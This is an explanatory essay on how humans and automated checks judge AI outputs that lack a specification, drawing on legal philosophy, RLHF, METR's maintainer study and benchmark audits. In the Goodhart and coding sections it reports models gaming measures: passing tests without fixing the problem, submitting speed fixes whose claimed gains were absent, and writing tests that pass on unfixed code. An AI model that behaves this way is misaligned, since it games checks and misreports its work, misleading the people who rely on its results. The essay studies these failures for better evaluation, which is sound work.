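# Human judgement and automated scoring of AI outputs when acceptable behaviour cannot be specified

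## What it means that acceptable behaviour cannot be specified

Evaluating an AI system means deciding whether its outputs are good enough to use. Some tasks have a *specification*, a statement made in advance that determines whether each possible output is acceptable. For example, a program that sorts a list must return the same items in the right order. Much of what people ask of language models has no specification, but people who read the outputs can often tell which are acceptable.

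In an invented example, a bank uses an AI system to draft replies to customers who have recently lost a relative. The bank can list every fact a reply must contain (the dead person's name, the accounts concerned, the documents the family has to send, the telephone number of the bereavement team), and a program can check for each one. A widow writes to ask whether the rent will still leave the joint account on Friday, and mentions that her husband died after eleven days in intensive care. The draft reply contains every fact on the list, but it opens by telling her how sorry the bank is about the eleven days in intensive care. Most people at the bank would not send it. Someone could add a rule against repeating details of a death, but the rule would fail when a son writes to correct the date of death on the bank's file, because a reply that leaves out the date is no use to him.

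### Why the specification is missing

"We can't specify it" can describe four situations: no complete rule exists, a rule exists but nobody has found it, people could write a rule but doing so would take more effort than it would save, or people disagree about what the rule should be. Each situation needs a different kind of evaluation.

The argument that no complete rule exists comes mostly from legal philosophy. H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but rereading it won't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because whoever wrote it was not thinking of toy cars. Hart calls this *open texture*, meaning that general words apply clearly to some cases but give no guidance in borderline ones. The term comes from the philosopher Friedrich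 Waismann. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann's example that nobody can define gold so precisely that no doubt could ever arise.

Hart traces the problem to ignorance and to unfinished aims. Rule-makers do not know every future combination of facts. They also have not fully decided what they want. Until the toy car turns up, nobody has chosen between quiet in the park and the children's pleasure. Unfinished aims are the deeper problem for anyone writing a specification, because there is not yet anything to write down. Hart thought that a rule detailed enough to settle every case beforehand was undesirable even as an ideal, because it would decide hard cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, went further and held that the wording of a rule could never determine an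 outcome by itself.

Even if an evaluator doesn't side with Fuller, Hart's narrower claim implies that someone with the authority to decide must be available when an unforeseen output arrives, and that a perfect score on the existing checks covers only what the people who wrote them foresaw. Grading outputs also changes the graders' own criteria, an effect called *criteria drift*. But Hart also explains why rules often work well. They work where one easily identified feature outweighs nearly everything that might accompany it. His example is killing, which the law can forbid outright with a short list of exceptions. Likewise, a bank letter addressed to the dead man is unacceptable almost whatever else it contains, so the bank should write that rule down and let a program apply it.

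In *Rules*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston describes how people have written rules that they didn't expect to cover every case. A modern chess manual gives *thin* rules, such as that the bishop moves diagonally and is worth more than a knight. Manuals from several centuries ago gave *thick* rules, which also explained when to give up a bishop for a knight anyway, for instance if the opponent seemed attached to the knight. Thick rules include examples, caveats and exceptions, and they suit a world that varies a good deal. The bank could write such guidance for its letters, with sample replies and notes on when to depart from them, but someone with good judgement would still have to apply it.

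Sometimes a rule exists but nobody has found it. Discussions of this case usually start with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) opens with the passage. Polanyi gave the example of recognising a face, since people can pick out a familiar one among thousands but usually cannot say how. But he granted that a motion study can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill whose owner could not have described them. Preston (2022) argues that the examples Polanyi used do not share the common pattern he found in them. So "tacit" describes what a person can explain at present, and is a poor guide to whether an explanation exists. Where experienced readers agree about letters without being able to say why, it is worth collecting their verdicts and looking for what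 separates the accepted letters from the rejected ones. Any reasons the readers give can then be treated as hypotheses and tested against the verdicts.

Acceptable behaviour may also go unspecified because of the cost of writing and maintaining the rules, and this is probably common. The head of the bereavement team might be able to write forty pages of rules that would settle whether nearly any letter was acceptable, and then revise them whenever the bank changed a product or a form. Having two people read a sample of drafts each week could easily be cheaper. It makes sense to write rules for easily stated faults that are frequent or serious, and to pay for human judgement on the rest.

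Disagreement is the situation that more work on rules or data will not fix. The bank's lawyers may want the deadline for returning documents in the first paragraph, while the bereavement team wants it at the end and the families are split. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) observes that the things people want to measure in AI systems are often abstract and even contested. Collecting a thousand more verdicts on the letters would measure the split more precisely but would not resolve it. Someone has to decide whose verdict counts, and evaluators who report only an average have made that decision without saying so. Hart made a similar point about the legal standard of a "fair rate", which requires a reasonable compromise between interests because there is no uniquely correct answer to discover.

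Most real tasks mix these situations. A rough way to tell them apart is to give two experienced readers the same letters. If they agree but cannot explain why, there may be a rule that nobody has found yet. If they agree and can explain at length, the obstacle is the effort of writing the rules down. If they still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, they want different things. If both have to stop and think about an odd letter before deciding, there was probably no rule for that letter until they made one.

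### Recognising a backflip

Judging behaviour can be easier than specifying it, even when a rule is available. In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Somebody normally has to write the formula for that reward, but Christiano and colleagues replaced the formula with people's choices.

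The procedure is a loop. The program moves a simulated robot, at first randomly. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the program trains to score well on the reward model. The person then compares new pairs of clips, chosen because the predictions of several versions of the reward model differ most on them.

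The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a number to each moment of a clip, given what the program observes ($o$) and does ($a$). Adding up those numbers gives a total for the clip, and the totals give the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

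The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, as with chess ratings. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible, so nobody has to say what makes one clip better. To allow for human error, the model assumes a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip with this method. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the training took about 900 bits of feedback, each a choice between two clips, and less than an hour of a person's time, while the program accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the figure does not show how many comparisons someone less sure of the goal would have needed. A later result suggests that the backflip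 was not a fluke. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a double backflip learned from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, with an interface in which a person compares whole groups of clips and each comparison yields several preferences.

OpenAI called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify", though its researchers did manage to specify it. They spent two hours writing a reward formula that multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends mainly on the robot's height, and it produced a backflip. The experiment therefore shows that a rule can take more work than judgement, but by itself it is no evidence that complete rules do not exist. Using judgement also saved only a modest amount of time. It seems more interesting that OpenAI considered the hand-written version a lot less elegant. The people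 comparing clips could reward elegance without having to define it, while the formula had no term for it.

### Five ways of scoring

An evaluator has roughly five ways to score an output. They differ in how much of what counts as acceptable someone must first put into words, from all of it to none.

| Way of scoring | What somebody must put into words | In the bank letters |
|---|---|---|
| *Programmed check*: a test that a computer program runs without judgement | Everything, in code | The account number matches the one on file |
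| *Rubric* applied by a person: a list of criteria in ordinary language | The criteria, but not how to recognise each one | "Answers the customer's question before asking for documents" |
| *Automated judge*: a language model asked to score or compare outputs | An instruction, with or without a rubric | A model reads the customer's message and the draft, and rates the draft |
| *Trained preference model*: a model fitted to many past human choices | Nothing, but somebody must supply the choices | A model predicts which of two drafts the staff would pick |
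| Unaided human judgement | Nothing | A member of the bereavement team reads the draft and decides |

Programmed checks cost little to run and give the same result every time, but You, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* that automatic metrics require a target that someone can formalise. They describe the automated judge as a function $\hat y = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the output, $C$ is the context the evaluator supplies and $\hat y$ is the verdict. Suppose the output is a letter promising to pay Friday's rent from a joint account that the bank froze yesterday. If neither the letter nor the context mentions the freeze, the judge cannot catch the problem unless the evaluator also gives it a way to look up the account.

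*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this ordering some theoretical support. It treats a written list of criteria as a compression of the examples behind it, and a formula as a further compression. Compression cannot add information, so in principle a rubric cannot predict people's choices better than the full record of those choices allows, nor can a program predict them better than a rubric. In every domain studied, trained models did predict human choices better than stated criteria. But the theory only limits how well each method can do, and a preference model fitted to two hundred bank letters may well do worse than a decent rubric.

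### What nobody can state, a machine may still learn

The trained preference model shows why a standard that cannot be stated may still be possible to automate. The two are easy to confuse, partly because a short description can look like a specification. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the task of picking out picture tiles that contain a traffic light as an example of one that a designer can fairly easily describe precisely. Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* takes the opposite view of nearly the same task, with stop signs. Berry grants that "Return only images that contain stop signs" is easy to write, but says that no specification anyone could act on identifies all and only those images.

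Berry has the stronger argument if a specification must settle every case, because the short sentence works only for a reader who can already recognise a stop sign. Software can still learn to find stop signs from labelled pictures. Without a specification, Berry proposes treating what people do in practice as correct and measuring how closely the software matches it. How close the match must be depends on the use. Suppose a program finds 190 of the 200 stop signs in a set of images but also returns 210 wrong images. That may be fine for collecting training pictures, since a person can remove the mistakes, but in a self-driving car it would cause constant needless braking.

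In 2014, Autor described how computer scientists try to get round Polanyi's problem, which is that people apply rules they don't understand. They build machines that infer those rules from human examples. This approach has since become routine for language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents preference data as a stand-in for an objective that nobody can write down precisely.

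How well learning from examples works depends on why the specification was missing. It works well for a rule that nobody has found, or that takes too much work to write, because the past choices already contain what the model needs. It helps less with cases nobody foresaw, like the toy car in the park. A model will score a kind of letter that the staff have never considered, but it does so by extending their old decisions to a question they have not yet decided. Daston counts even machine learning among the thin rules because it learns from a selection of past data and fails when the present breaks with the past. Where people disagree, a model fitted to their pooled choices will tend to favour whichever group supplied more of those choices.

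### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In AI, a system trained or selected for a high score will come to produce whatever raises the score, including outputs that lack the quality the score was meant to measure.

The effect is much older than computers. For almost five hundred years, Daston writes, European cities issued detailed rules against luxurious clothing, and tailors kept finding ways around them. When a city banned beaked shoes, the next season's shoes had buckles and rosettes. Something similar would happen if the bank rewarded drafts for containing a sentence of condolence. Every letter would include one, and soon they would all use the same sentence.

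The problem remains when there is no written rule. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a language model trained on 60,000 human labels to summarise texts. The researchers had asked the labellers only to ensure that summaries were accurate. The labellers preferred sentences copied whole from the original, so the model learned to copy.

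## Work that passes the automated check and is rejected by professionals

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found that software project maintainers reject a large share of the AI-written code that passes its tests. This happens even though code ought to be the easiest AI output to check automatically, because a program can run it.

Much of the evidence comes from *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task is a real problem that somebody reported and a programmer later fixed. The AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that two sets of tests, which the AI system never sees, then run on the result. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. Those in the second set pass on the old code and must still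 pass, to check that the fix has not broken anything else.

In a real project, a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the code, also reads the fix and decides whether to *merge* it (make it part of the project).

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed such changes. They came from three of the twelve projects behind SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (which generates documentation) and pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks, and 47 of the original human-written fixes, which the projects had merged. They worked on GitHub, as such projects normally do, and METR asked them to decide much as they would in real life. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed from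 the style.

After an adjustment explained below, the models scored on average about 24 percentage points higher on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews. According to METR's summary, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The maintainer gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor (for example, wordy or against the project's conventions). The first two are faults that the tests are meant to catch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more cases where it had passed without fixing the problem. They accepted hardly any more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the rejections were now for code quality alone.

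METR also expressed the gap as a difference in *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. The exact values are uncertain because the tasks do not vary much in length, but METR considers the large difference reliable.

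Some features of the set-up favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files from the models' changes and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. On the other hand, the maintainers worked without the automatic checks that usually run on every change. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed changes, covering 27 tasks, and found one task where a valid fix had failed the tests.

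### The baseline adjustment

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 human-written changes, although the projects had merged every one of them. If reviewers turn down a third of work that was good enough at the time, a model's raw acceptance rate will make it look worse than it is. METR therefore divides one rate by the other:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of the model's changes accepted}}{\text{share of the merged human changes accepted}} = \frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

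A model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50% because its rate is half that of the human fixes. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap is about 35 points instead of 24. These two gaps imply that the models averaged roughly 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers, or about 33% after adjustment.

The 68% understates human reliability, because a yes-or-no verdict turns a small difference of opinion into a complete one. The maintainers also rated each change's progress towards being mergeable. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, and some 85% of them were rated 80% or higher, so most of the disagreement was about the last details. METR repeated the analysis counting any change rated above 80% as a pass, and the results were very similar. Fussiness about last details therefore does not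 explain why the models did worse with the maintainers than on the tests.

Some of the 32% may not be noise. A project's standards can change over the years, and the maintainer reviewing a fix now may not be the one who merged it. There may also be error in the other direction, since some maintainers may have recognised a fix that was already in their project and approved it for that reason.

The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a change they should have rejected, which favours the models. Suppose they wrongly accept 10% of the bad changes. A raw rate of 34% would then mean that about 41% of the model's changes were good, rather than 50%. (If $q$ is the share of good changes, $0.68q + 0.10(1-q) = 0.34$ gives $q \approx 0.41$.) The baseline is also small, at 47 changes. Sampling error alone would allow a true baseline rate anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and dividing 34%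 by rates in that range gives results from 43% to 63%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Even so, including work of known quality takes little effort, and other evaluations could do the same. The bank could mix the AI drafts with unmarked letters that the bereavement team sent last year and still approves of. If the readers pass only 70 of 100 old letters, a system with 60 of 100 drafts passed is doing better than it seems.

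The AI systems had one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It also thinks better instructions could remove many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, so the 24 points come from systems that are now old.

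The study is also weak evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest and Sphinx had one maintainer each, it is impossible to tell how much of that spread comes from the projects rather than the individual reviewers.

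### What the tests had no way of catching

METR had tried the comparison on a smaller scale in August 2025. METR's *Research Update* describes 18 tasks from two large projects, which had taken their human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff, rather than the maintainers, then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood. They looked for five kinds of failure:

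| Kind of failure | In the 11 changes that failed the tests | In the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Major parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 2 of 4 |

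Below the first row, failures were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that didn't. Four changes are too few to establish much, but this is the expected result, since the tests only run the code and don't check whether it is documented. Some of these failures can be found without a human reader. Programs that check formatting and types have long existed, so an evaluator could close part of the gap by adding more automated checks, but poor documentation and hard-to-read code would remain.

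METR estimated that the four changes that passed needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. That is a rough guess by people who did not maintain the projects, but if it is right, the agent's work was a useful start. Both projects are also large and mature, with high standards. A small private project might have merged some of these changes.

A check's *false accept rate*, the share of unacceptable outputs that it passes, can be misleading. Here it was 4 out of 15, or 27%, yet all four changes that passed were unacceptable, so someone who merged whatever passed would have merged only work that needed repair. The rate is a poor guide to the quality of the outputs that pass unless one also knows how many of the outputs were good to begin with.

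### Tests that reject correct work

Tests also fail some acceptable outputs. The share they fail is their *false reject rate*. METR's spot check suggested that such failures were rare, but OpenAI checked the tasks where they were most likely. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a person.

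The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that depended on details the task never mentioned. In one task, the AI system had to make a tool called pylint read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests load a function that the original programmer named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy had dealt with three separate problems. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

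The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to check one particular fix and had no reason to think about other people's solutions. The tests became a problem when somebody reused them as a specification. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks to screen out faults of this kind, but their review did not catch the problem in time.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with, although The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, which is still enough to make comparisons between the best models unreliable. The top score had reached 80.9%, and faulty tests could account for much of the remaining 19%.

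A pass on a faulty task may also be a bad sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorised the setting from the software's release notes. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark that makes its rivals look good. That is a reason for caution about OpenAI's recommendation to retire it, but OpenAI published examples of the faulty tests that anyone can look up.

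OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions, and 200 were judged broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so more may be broken.

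This audit found that some SWE-bench Pro tests were too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged thin coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Because the benchmark contains both kinds of error, a model's true ability could be higher or lower than its score.

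### Merged fixes that do not work

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to treat the maintainer's decision as the truth and the tests as a poor imitation of it. The researchers collected 1,262 fixes that AI coding agents had submitted to 582 public projects to make software run faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on.

Qi and colleagues then measured the software's speed before and after each of 30 merged fixes, running each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes. Eighteen fixes made the software faster by at least as much as any figure the agent had claimed. Three helped less than claimed. The other nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the software did in ways their descriptions did not mention. One sped up a search, but the search then failed to find keys inserted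 in descending order.

All 30 fixes came with new or altered tests. In 17 of the 28 cases where those tests could run on the old, unfixed code, they passed there too, so they would have passed whether or not the fix did anything. A busy maintainer might still find them reassuring. Qi and colleagues describe one such test, submitted to the build tool Rsbuild, that allows 100 milliseconds for an operation the old code finishes in about 41 microseconds. The software would have to become more than 2,000 times slower before that test failed. Running a new test on the old code first is an easy way to detect this problem.

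The 30 fixes are not a random sample, because Qi and colleagues needed projects they could build and measure. The result of 18 out of 30 therefore cannot be generalised to all merged fixes. They also tested some rejected fixes, but with a different method, so the study cannot be used to tell whether maintainers pick the better ones.

It is unclear how much judgement went into these merges. Many of the people who merged the fixes were running the AI agent themselves. Of the 306 fixes these operators merged on their own, they merged 209 within an hour, nearly always without a written comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio project, took four minutes to merge a change meant to store some results so that the software need not compute them again. The new code never saves the results, so it still computes them every time it works from decoded audio. METR paid its maintainers to read carefully,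 so their verdicts deserve more weight than a quick merge like this one.

When somebody else made the decision, the agent's history with the project seems to have mattered more than the fix. The acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% as an agent built up a record of merged work in a project, while most of the features of the fixes that the researchers coded did not distinguish accepted fixes from rejected ones. In the crewAI project, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines of code that duplicated some data. Nobody approved the proposal, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and the change was merged within 14 minutes. One such pair could be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to hide the author's identity from the judge, as METR did.

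Speed is also hard to judge by reading code. A maintainer can see that code is convoluted, but usually has to time it to learn whether it is faster, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected cases. A well-made programmed check would judge speed better than a professional.

### GDPval: professional work outside software

Most professional work has no equivalent of a test suite. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, relies on professionals to compare the work directly. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, property managers and industrial engineers. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a sales forecast or a set of slides, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

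For the public tasks, other professionals from the same occupation received the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

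Ranking two pieces of work does not show whether either is acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues took cases where GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other experts how bad its work was. The most common answer was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", the latter meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's work. An evaluator who needs to know whether to send a bank letter should therefore ask that question separately.

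Because the human grading was so slow, OpenAI also built an automated judge from GPT-5 and measured how closely it matched the professionals. Each verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For a human verdict $H$ and an automated verdict $A$, agreement is the average of

$$1 - |H - A|$$

so that the same verdict earns full credit, a tie against a preference earns half, and opposite preferences earn nothing. The automated judge agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A difference of five points sounds small, but two graders who tossed coins to pick a winner would agree 50% of the time. Measured from there, the automated judge gets about three quarters of the way to the agreement between two professionals.

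Agreement was lower when the judge, itself an OpenAI model, assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. The judge also had no internet access, could run only Python code and processed sounds other than speech poorly. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because of such limits, and they still recommend human experts for grading.

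GDPval supports METR's guess that better instructions can remove some complaints. More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, a fault that the graders noticed at once but nobody had thought to test for. A longer prompt that told the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting eliminated the squares. The prompt, together with some changes to the model's tools, also improved GPT-5's results with the human graders by about five percentage points.

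Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified that February, it cited GDPval's grading by trained reviewers as expensive but increasingly necessary. Newer models now mostly appear on a separate ranking, the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs using the 220 public tasks. It rates models from blind comparisons between pairs of outputs, with a system like the one used for chess players. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was in first place with 1890 points, ahead of GPT-5.5. These points rate models relative to one another, so they cannot be compared with the 47.6% from 2025, which compared a model's work with a professional's.

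## How people recognise an acceptable output, and how to draw out their criteria

METR had its maintainers give the main reason for each rejection. Many evaluators do the same and then turn the reasons into a rubric. But people often reach a verdict before they have a reason, and the reason they give afterwards may have had little influence on the verdict. The order in which an evaluator asks for verdicts and reasons therefore matters.

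### Recognition comes first

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. Typically, a commander looked at the building, recognised the kind of fire it was, and so knew what to watch for and what usually worked. He imagined taking the usual action, and if he saw no problem with it, he took it. Commanders mostly didn't weigh one option against another, although the researchers had expected them to. Klein called this way of deciding *recognition-primed decision making*.

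In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire did not respond as it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. At the time, he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

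Something similar probably happens when the head of the bank's bereavement team reads a draft that tells a widower to return his wife's debit card. The draft resembles hundreds of letters she has approved, but she hesitates. A minute later she works out why. The widower mentioned that he does the shopping with that card, and the draft doesn't tell him how to pay for food next week.

Klein's evidence is weak because it consists largely of what commanders remembered and said about their own thinking. Commanders also find out quickly whether they were right about a fire, while a bank rarely finds out so quickly about a letter. This difference affects how far anyone should trust a feeling that something is right.

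School marking seems to work similarly. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that markers typically decide first whether a student is a high, middle or low achiever, then choose a mark within that range. The paper describes this practice without measuring it, but one of its cases shows the risk of this approach. A student named tax avoidance and environmental damage as harms done by multinational companies, but spelled so badly that the tutor wrote "Incomprehensible" and gave 0 out of 4. An automated marking system that used explicit criteria recovered some of the meaning and gave 1.

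In another case, the tutor gave full marks to an answer about Australia's trade and income deficit, but the automated system gave it 1 out of 4. The system's designers had required arguments on both sides, although the official guidance also accepts an answer that argues only one side. So people can miss an answer's merit on first reading, and a written criterion can be wrong.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

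Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are bad at identifying the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers examined four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. They attributed their choices to the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

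According to Wikipedia's *Introspection illusion*, Nisbett and Wilson concluded in 1977 that their subjects had "little or no introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". In their view, people can report the contents of their minds, such as a feeling of dislike, but not the process that produced it. A review ten years later objected that the idea of a "process" was unclear and that unambiguous tests were hard to devise. In 2002 Wilson admitted that the original claims had gone too far.

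Even the weaker version is useful to an evaluator. A reader who says that a letter strikes her as cold is reporting a feeling, and she is probably right about it. If she adds that it is cold because it lacks condolences, she is proposing a cause, which an evaluator can test by adding a sentence of condolence and asking her again. If the letter still seems cold to her, something else is making it seem that way.

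### When giving reasons changes the verdict

Asking people for reasons can also change their judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste and rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated for quality. Before giving their ratings, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of about 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with about 0.55 for the other students, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect agreement.

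JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching version of the experiment, summarises the explanation that looking for reasons drew attention to features that stood out but hardly mattered. For instance, a student might find it easy to write about lumps and then rate the jam as though lumps were important.

The second experiment comes closer to using a rubric. In it, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler thought that rating many attributes had made the courses look more alike. Rubric scores can bunch together in the same way, so that a letter with one unforgivable sentence scores close to a good letter because it does well on nine other criteria.

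Whether the students' judgements got worse is debatable, because there is no correct taste in jam, and moving away from the experts' ratings is a fault only if those ratings are the right standard. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded that a changed attitude is not necessarily worse and might even be better informed. They also tried a measure that doesn't depend on experts, asking students how satisfied they were with a poster they had chosen to take home. A few weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied than those who had not.

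The harm also seems to depend on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating unknown quantities. Judging the tone of a bank letter seems closer to the first task, and checking whether a deadline is correct seems closer to the second. None of these experiments tested professionals judging work in their own field, and professionals usually have a better vocabulary for that work than students have for describing jam. Still, recording the verdict before asking for the reason takes no extra effort.

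### Criteria drift

If people form their reasons after reaching a verdict, they form their criteria then too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine people building an evaluation, all of whom had worked on products that use language models. They received 100 tweets and a model's attempts to extract up to three well-known people or things from each, with a one-sentence description. The model was instructed not to extract hashtags.

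The participants used a tool called EvalGen, in which a language model suggests criteria that the user can edit. For each criterion, the tool writes several candidate checks, some as code and some as instructions to an automated judge. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match the grades.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Most started with the criteria, and one of these said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The two who graded first were glad they had, and one discovered rules missing from the model's instructions. Shankar and colleagues called these changes in the criteria *criteria drift* and concluded that nobody can settle the criteria completely before people have judged some outputs.

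Evaluators changed their criteria in two ways. They added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, or they changed what an existing criterion meant. Five of the nine participants did each.

The second kind covers both clarifying a criterion and relaxing it. One participant required outputs to contain no hashtags, and realised only after grading several that he also objected to "Nike" when the tweet had said "#Nike". Another participant with the same criterion accepted "Nike" as long as the # was gone. Grading helped the first participant find out what he meant. Two participants began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun, saw how often the model failed, and decided it was enough if most were. They may have realised that the stricter rule was unreasonable, or they may just have got used to the model's mistakes.

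One participant resisted drift in his grading. He twice marked an output as bad, although he didn't think it was, to stay consistent with his earlier grades. Someone who saw only the grades would think he was a reliable judge.

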